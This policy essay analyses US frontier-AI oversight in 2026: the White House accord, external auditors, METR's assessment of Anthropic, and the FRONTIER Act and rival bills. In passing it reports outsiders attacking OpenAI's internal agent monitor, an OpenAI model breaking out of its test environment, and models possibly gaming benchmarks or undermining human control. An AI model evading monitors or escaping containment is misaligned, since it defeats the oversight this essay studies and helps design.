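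The plan also handles secrets sensibly. An AI evaluator would soon have to protect findings that were matters of national security, which FINRA has never had to do, and foreign spies would want to get into its computers. Under the plan, the public would see ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous abilities. A small group of cleared intelligence staff could tell the evaluators what threats to look for, but would not write the tests. Having these rules in place before the first alarming result would make it harder for officials to classify everything afterwards.

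They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test score, because a model can change weeks after a test, and they would say openly that early results are provisional. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because people in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to trust a certification that American companies paid for.

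The plan is weaker on funding and enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues do not name a neutral funder for the standards. If the companies' multi-year commitments also pay for the evaluations, the testers would still depend on the firms they test. Three organisations might also take a long time to agree on a test that one could write in a month. Bengio's objection also remains, because a developer could decline to sign a commitment. If it signed and failed every test, the evaluators could publish a bad rating but could not stop the release.

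## Outside auditors and nonprofit assessors of AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document under which each company writes its own safety controls and hires an outsider to check them. This arrangement needs neither a regulator nor an industry standards body. The six companies are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also build large models but did not sign.

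Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems they were not meant to touch.
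2. An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

The voluntary safety pact that Trump and AI CEOs signed creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also said he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who would sit on it.

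The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to two. By 31 December, each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

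### What the accord leaves open

Auditors don't have to meet any set qualifications. Under the accord they are supposed to be independent, but each company decides what that means, and it could hire a nonprofit, an accounting firm or a consultancy that also sells it other services.

Each company also sets the standard it is audited against. Auditors are due a month before the minimum internal standards, so in early January an auditor may have little more than a roadmap to audit against. The six companies could end up with six different standards, and the company with the weakest standard would pass most easily. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might eventually provide some.

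Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December and receive the first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. It is also undecided how much of the auditors' findings the public will see.

If the auditor finds a failure, the accord relies on the board committee to get it fixed. That may work at some companies, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a committee that disagreed with him would be in a weak position. A company that broke a public promise might also face a lawsuit for misleading its customers or shareholders, but someone outside the company would first have to find out. The White House could complain too, though it has reasons to be lenient. The Straits Times notes that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee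 aligned with the president.

### Auditing a promise and testing a product

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The White House's December statement said the auditor's job was "to monitor model safety", which could mean something quite different.

An audit compares what a company does with what it has promised, or with some other written standard, while a test measures what the product does, regardless of any promise. If a developer promised to run an automatic monitor over every AI agent its staff use, an auditor would ask for the logs and check whether the monitor covered every agent and whether anyone followed up on its alarms. A tester would give an agent a forbidden task and try to get it past the monitor.

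A company that consistently runs a useless monitor would pass the audit but fail the test. A company with an excellent monitor might pass the test but fail the audit if it mistakenly left the monitor off for a tenth of its agents.

OpenAI's monitoring shows why a company needs both auditors and testers. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks inside OpenAI with the research group Redwood Research, attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An auditor who only confirmed that the monitor was running would have missed them. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An auditor would check that the patches are in place, and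 a tester would check that they work.

Auditors and assessors both depend on the company's cooperation, because they can't buy its logs or an unreleased model the way the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety buys cars to crash-test. Auditors also need promises specific enough to check, such as "We review every alarm within 24 hours" rather than "We take security seriously."

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks most of what AI companies now say about the risk of losing control of their models is too vague to audit (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She says no company's public claims cover all the important questions about this risk. She also says nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, since training may just have taught models to do well on the benchmarks that companies report. She would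 therefore put less effort into verifying claims and more into investigation, in which outsiders form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence and publish it.

Cotra is recommending a kind of investigation that her own employer does. But she is right that an auditor cannot certify a model as safe when there is no agreed meaning of "safe". An auditor can establish more modest facts, such as whether a monitor was on and whether anyone read its output. Under the accord, auditors assess controls, which is sensible if the companies' January standards are specific enough to check.

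### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an investigation rather than an audit, is the most thorough outside look at an AI company so far. It examined how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. This matters for any form of oversight because everyone else has half as long to react if a company improves its models twice as fast.

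Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the question. They held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the company's own use of AI. The data covered both released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not move freely through Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased models without restriction.

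The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on this scale since October 2025 with how fast they had improved before. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That figure depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Earlier measurements may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though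 it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gains 20, AI would account for about eight of the extra 10. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to performance elsewhere, since models now get nearly everything right on many of them and real work is rarely as well specified as benchmark tasks.

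METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In a risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, whose central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

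The public sentence left readers more reassured than the private report would have, though it was not false, and no test of a model could have revealed that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's report may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

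### What Anthropic took out

Readers can't check METR's central conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

This matters more because the public evidence is not strong. From that evidence alone, a reader could defend a figure of 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, or one close to 3. METR settled on about 2 partly because of evidence it saw but cannot describe. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

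Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if the danger is that AI is advancing too fast, a report that showed every developer how to go faster would make it worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two further reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

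The same redaction can serve all of these purposes, and a reader can't tell which one was the deciding reason. Competitors would value an estimate of how much a new training method helps. They would also value a forecast of the next model's abilities, but investors would have wanted that too, and Anthropic sold shares to the public the same month. The company that benefits from a redaction should not be the only one to judge whether it is necessary.

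Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Cotra argues that published evidence lets companies copy each other's safety methods, which they seldom share privately for legal and social reasons. She adds that it brings in scientists who do not profit from faster AI development and lets people judge the evaluators. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict could be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone noticing. Six weeks after she wrote this, her colleagues published their report without most of its best evidence.

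METR did at least negotiate the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. The report has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and much lighter review, was done under stricter terms. Anthropic could have vetoed it altogether but redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access will probably mean more redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

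One way to reduce the problem without publishing everything is to let an outsider read the full version. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), suggests that Congress subpoena it. The government's own testing centre could also read it, although a company might hesitate to show its secrets to a department that can restrict its exports.

Another way is to put a time limit on redactions. A training method that gives a company an edge in November 2026 will probably be worth much less a year later, when competitors have found it or something better. Publishing the evidence then would do the company little harm and would let outsiders check whether METR had judged well. It would come too late for anyone who had to make a decision in the meantime, so time limits would work best alongside a confidential reader with the power to act.

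### Who could do the audits

METR has the most experience. It lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which include four of the accord's six signatories. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised it for not adequately supporting its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

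On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Akinai (2026) reported that six people got company hardware, desks and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable AI models.

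Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make outside audits of AI developers normal practice. AVERI, a nonprofit funded by donations, has proposed grading audits by depth, from a short review of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Grades like these would be useful under the accord, because "hired an external auditor" could describe either kind of audit.

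Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The rules are reasonable, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. A nonprofit can also meet them more easily than a consulting firm can. A firm that earns fees by helping businesses adopt a developer's models has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if nobody pays it for the audit.

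An assessor that takes no money can still have conflicts of interest. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

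That standard might rule out many of the people who know enough to do the work, since the field is small and its members often know each other. METR's record of criticism also suggests that its ties have not made it lenient. A better reason to worry is that METR, like the government's testing centre, needs companies' consent. METR says that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

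Financial auditors face a similar problem because the companies they audit pay them. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and penalise those that do poor work. An equivalent for AI could set rules on conflicts of interest and settle disputes over redactions without evaluating any models itself. This would be a much smaller job than licensing models, and it would help most if the law also made audits compulsory, as some bills in Congress would.

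Gyges thinks METR has too few staff. Going by the assessment, two and a half people at each of the six companies would come to 15, which is affordable, but they would answer only one question per company every eleven weeks. An auditor under the accord would have to check controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as the models' general behaviour, and would need still more people to test those controls.

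Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in September compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check halfway through the assessment. The check would have examined how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A bank can't cancel part of its supervisor's examination in this way. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

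## A federal AI agency with power to block a model

METR was inside Anthropic by invitation, so Anthropic could drop part of the assessment and redact much of the report. A federal agency with statutory authority would not need an invitation, and it could keep a model off the market even if the developer disagreed with its findings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has it over aircraft. Congress has not given any agency equivalent power over AI, but several bills drafted since July 2026 would grant it.

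### From an "FDA for algorithms" to an aviation regulator

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. The makers and sellers of a certified system would have limited liability, while those of an uncertified one would have to pay for any harm it caused, however careful they had been. This light form of regulation works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for disasters. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its owners lose at most $10 billion.

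Andrew Tutt went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which proposed a federal agency to regulate complex algorithms. He compared them to drugs, which may work well even though nobody can fully explain why or predict how they will fail. The agency would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could require disclosure, limit how algorithms were used, and keep some off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

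But a drug trial has a defined disease and a defined group of patients, and a general-purpose model has neither. It would be hard to say what a model that writes poems, reads scans and runs a warehouse should be effective at. A Senate bill of December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), avoided this difficulty by covering only national security. The bill, which never passed, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models and would have prohibited companies from deploying risky ones.

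Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, revived the idea on 10 June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma. He thinks the cyber abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview have since settled the question, and that governments should now treat frontier models as they treat aircraft.

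Amodei's plan would require a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would check for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to these four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

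The FAA is an imperfect precedent for an AI agency because it relied too much on a manufacturer to judge whether a plane was safe. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had the power to ground the plane, and did so for 20 months, but only after the crashes. An AI agency would be tempted to rely on AI companies in the same way, since they employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

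Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States could now stop a frontier model but had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough. That is a good argument for a statute, even for people who distrust regulators, because without one the government may still have the power to block models but no rules for using it.

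In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an American agency to license the most capable models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he now proposes an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. The forum could reach developers that no American law covers. But governments would have to agree to it, and withholding American models is a weak threat against a country that builds its own.

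In the United States, OpenAI has asked for less than Amodei has. OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the bills on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and put developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

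- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the Under Secretary about serious incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
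- **Very large frontier developers** had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. They must also retain a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This looks like a mistake. If, for example, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take half that in 2027. The law would then no longer cover its developer, although the model would be just as dangerous. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must consider advances in efficiency, but those are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

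The rules for evaluators would fix several weaknesses of the White House accord. An evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the industry, and it could see unredacted records at any time. A company could black out parts of the public report only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets or national security, and would have to describe what it had removed and why. If an official thought the company had removed too much, the Under Secretary could read the full version and decide. Under the bill, Anthropic would no longer have the final say over what an evaluator published, as it did with METR.

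The company would still choose its evaluator, which is the problem credit-rating agencies had. The bill's main defence is that an evaluator can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be too dangerous. But the bill also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proves wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, so a careless evaluator could lose its licence but would not owe damages.

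The standard that evaluators apply is also open to question. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with benefits worth $50 billion and a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $20 billion. Aviation regulators instead require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion for each hour of flight, however useful the aircraft is. A benefit test also favours the developer, which knows most about the benefits and has an incentive to estimate them generously.

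### Stopping a model

The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

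If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the company could ask for a hearing until 11 March. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order and rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. Breaking either order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

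The company could go to court only after the final order, except to bring constitutional claims. Fable was offline for less than three weeks in June, so under this timetable the dispute could have ended before a judge reviewed it. That is a real disadvantage for the developer, but Anthropic would have received the government's reasons and evidence, and a list of conditions for bringing the model back online. Congress would also have received a copy of the order within three days.

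The order could cover development and use inside the company as well as release, which matters because the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment had not been released. The order could do much less about a model that people had already downloaded. It would apply to altered copies, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It probably couldn't reach a stranger with a copy on a server abroad.

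The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent another improvised use of export controls on those grounds, but an administration could still use the older law by citing a lesser risk.

It is less clear who would run all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", with fewer resources than an earlier and broader draft would have given the government's testing centre. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, evaluators and what counts as a significant change to a model. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order, but could ignore the advice.

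### The rival bills

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, guarantee evaluators access, and allow corrective orders backed by penalties. Most faults are not imminent catastrophes and would not justify shutting down a model. Corrective orders would let the office do more than criticise the company in those cases.

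On the same day, three other members of the House published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check companies' work, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

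Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, in which no advanced model could be released without approval. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would test the models.

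Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which is narrower than its chief executive's essay. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

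| Proposal | Office | What triggers a block | Power | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New office in the Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Overrode some in July; stronger ones survive in the revision |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Serious and immediate danger | Emergency halt, civil penalties | Stronger ones survive |
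| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Lack of approval | Licence before release | Stronger ones survive |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not settled in September | Model judged unsafe | Block release, subject to challenge in court | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk above fixed thresholds | Block release or use | Some overridden |

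The most important difference between licensing and emergency powers is what happens if the office does nothing. Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until the office approves it, so a slow or short-staffed office delays every release. With emergency powers alone, a model goes on sale unless the office objects, so the same office lets dangerous models through. Licensing is safer if the office is incompetent, but much more expensive. Given the doubts about the office's resources, this difference matters more than the exact wording of the trigger.

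Opinion on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has shifted quickly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan. The July bill still barred states from adding duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. By December, Hashim and colleagues reported that none of the three main bills would displace stronger state laws. More than a dozen groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, had asked the Senate in a September letter to leave such laws in place (ARI, 2026).

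Preemption makes the most sense for decisions about release. A developer can't easily sell one model in Texas and another in California, so the strictest state could decide for the whole country. Preemption makes much less sense for disclosure, because a company can send nearly the same report to several states with little extra work.

### The case for leaving AI to existing agencies

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer set out much of the case against a new agency in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), published by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Thierer was then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that has made similar arguments.

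One objection is that no single field of expertise covers every use of a general-purpose technology like AI. Someone who can judge whether a model reads X-rays well may not be able to judge whether it lends money fairly. The FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI, NHTSA can recall driverless cars, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that lies about its chatbot. A central AI agency would have to learn all of these fields or overrule people who knew more. Lorica (2026) takes the same view in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* and prefers to apply existing laws to each sector.

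This argument is convincing against an agency for all AI, such as Tutt's, but much less so against the present bills, which don't cover AI used for X-rays or loans. The bills deal with a few dangers that come from the model itself, whatever people use it for. A general-purpose chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is not regulated as a medical device or a car, and the FTC can do little if the company never lied about it. Police can arrest the person responsible, but perhaps only after people have died. Testing for these dangers takes a common set of skills, some of which the government's testing centre already has.

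Another objection is that licensing protects large companies. They already have lawyers, security teams and friends in government, while a start-up would need to acquire them before earning anything. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. It is reasonable to be suspicious when the leaders of the biggest laboratories ask for regulation.

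The FRONTIER Act's tiers address much of this, because only very large developers would need a licensed evaluator. But tiers based on money make sense only if danger grows with revenue, and a small company with a clever method could build a model as dangerous as a rich competitor's. The bill sensibly lets emergency orders reach any frontier developer, however small, though the computing threshold could still exclude such a company.

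The best-supported objection is that the agency would cause delay, and some of the evidence comes from Amodei. In the same essay, he complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he wants faster approval for medicines discovered with AI. A frontier model becomes outdated much sooner than that. Delay also does harm that is hard to see, as when a patient has a disease that a better model would have diagnosed, or criminals find a flaw in a company's software that a better model would have already fixed.

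Whether a review is worth the delay depends on a few quantities. It passes the test if

*pqL* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *q* is the chance that the review catches it, *L* is the loss that a dangerous release would cause, and *D* is the cost of waiting. Suppose that one model in 100 is dangerous, the review catches half of those, and each would cause $20 billion in damage. The review is then worth $100 million per model. If each week of delay costs the public $25 million, a review is worth having for up to four weeks and harmful after that. These numbers are invented, but they show why a review needs a deadline. They also show that a test that misses most dangerous models may do more harm than good, even if it is quick.

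The critics' objections therefore hold for a licensing agency without deadlines or good tests. But the formula also counts against having no review. If *L* were the loss from a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, even a poor test could justify months of waiting. Much of the disagreement is about how likely such a disaster is. Lorica, for example, says he thinks the odds of AI causing a catastrophe are low.

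Lorica's sharper criticism concerns some proposals that would make companies evaluate internal models before using them to build successor models. He asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. The FRONTIER Act assigns most of these decisions to the Under Secretary and the licensed evaluators but leaves the criteria for later.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, offered a middle position in Ryan Clough's *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy* (2018). It proposed a federal body that would develop expertise in AI and share it with existing regulators, which would keep their own powers. A bank supervisor who suspected that a lending model was unfair could borrow an expert to examine it, instead of hiring one for a problem that rarely came up. This meets the objection about expertise, because banking experts would work with AI experts.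 It also avoids creating a new licence that large companies could use to protect themselves.

But expert advice helps only if the regulator receiving it has the power to act. Existing agencies can act on lending, medicine and cars, but none has a clear mandate to stop a general-purpose model that is too good at attacking computers, as the improvised use of export controls in June showed. Public Knowledge's body and a blocking power therefore suit different problems, and the same technical staff could serve both. The bills come fairly close to this arrangement by putting the new office inside the Commerce Department, which already houses the testing centre.

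### What the courts allow

Frazier expected judges to suspend and then overturn an ambitious agency's rules. Three Supreme Court decisions bear on whether he was right.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources. It held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. This is a serious obstacle to regulating AI with old laws. The FTC would probably lose in court if it claimed that its authority over unfair business practices let it license every frontier model. A statute expressly letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model would mostly remove the problem.

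*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but must do so in the statute. The FRONTIER Act does this in places, for example by directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

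The bill is less careful with its most important phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, any model that carries such a chance today qualifies, even if the disaster is years away. A company would reply that "imminent" means the harm must be close. Before *Loper Bright*, a court might have accepted the Secretary's reading. Now a judge would decide between the two readings, perhaps during an emergency, so Congress would do well to settle the meaning first.

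The third decision concerns independence. For 90 years, Congress had been able to create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority classified the power to write binding rules, judge cases and sue on the government's behalf as executive, so the president must be able to control it by removing officials. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without such a reason. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court found that it has a distinct historical tradition.

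An AI agency that could block a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its head from dismissal. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials. A fixed term for the director of the testing centre might therefore give less protection than it appears to.

Congress can also require the Senate to confirm the agency's head. It can require a minimum number of commissioners to be in office before the agency acts, or a vote that includes a member of the opposition party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. That risk would be too high in the first few days of responding to a dangerous model, but reasonable for an order lasting months. For example, one official could issue the 45-day order, and a commission with members of both parties could vote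 on any extension.

The ruling also leaves room for an independent tester. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as saying that Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". GAO is roughly this kind of agency. A similar one could test models and publish its findings without taking orders from the White House, but it could not block them.

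A clear statute would thus answer much of Frazier's worry about judges, at least for stopping a single model. The FRONTIER Act keeps most challenges out of court until there is a final order, and then lets a judge overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A clear statute would help less with general safety rules. NHTSA had one too, and lost cases because judges wanted evidence that the technology it required was practicable. A developer could attack the minimum requirements for safety frameworks in the same way, and there is less good evidence about how to make a frontier model safe than there is about brakes.

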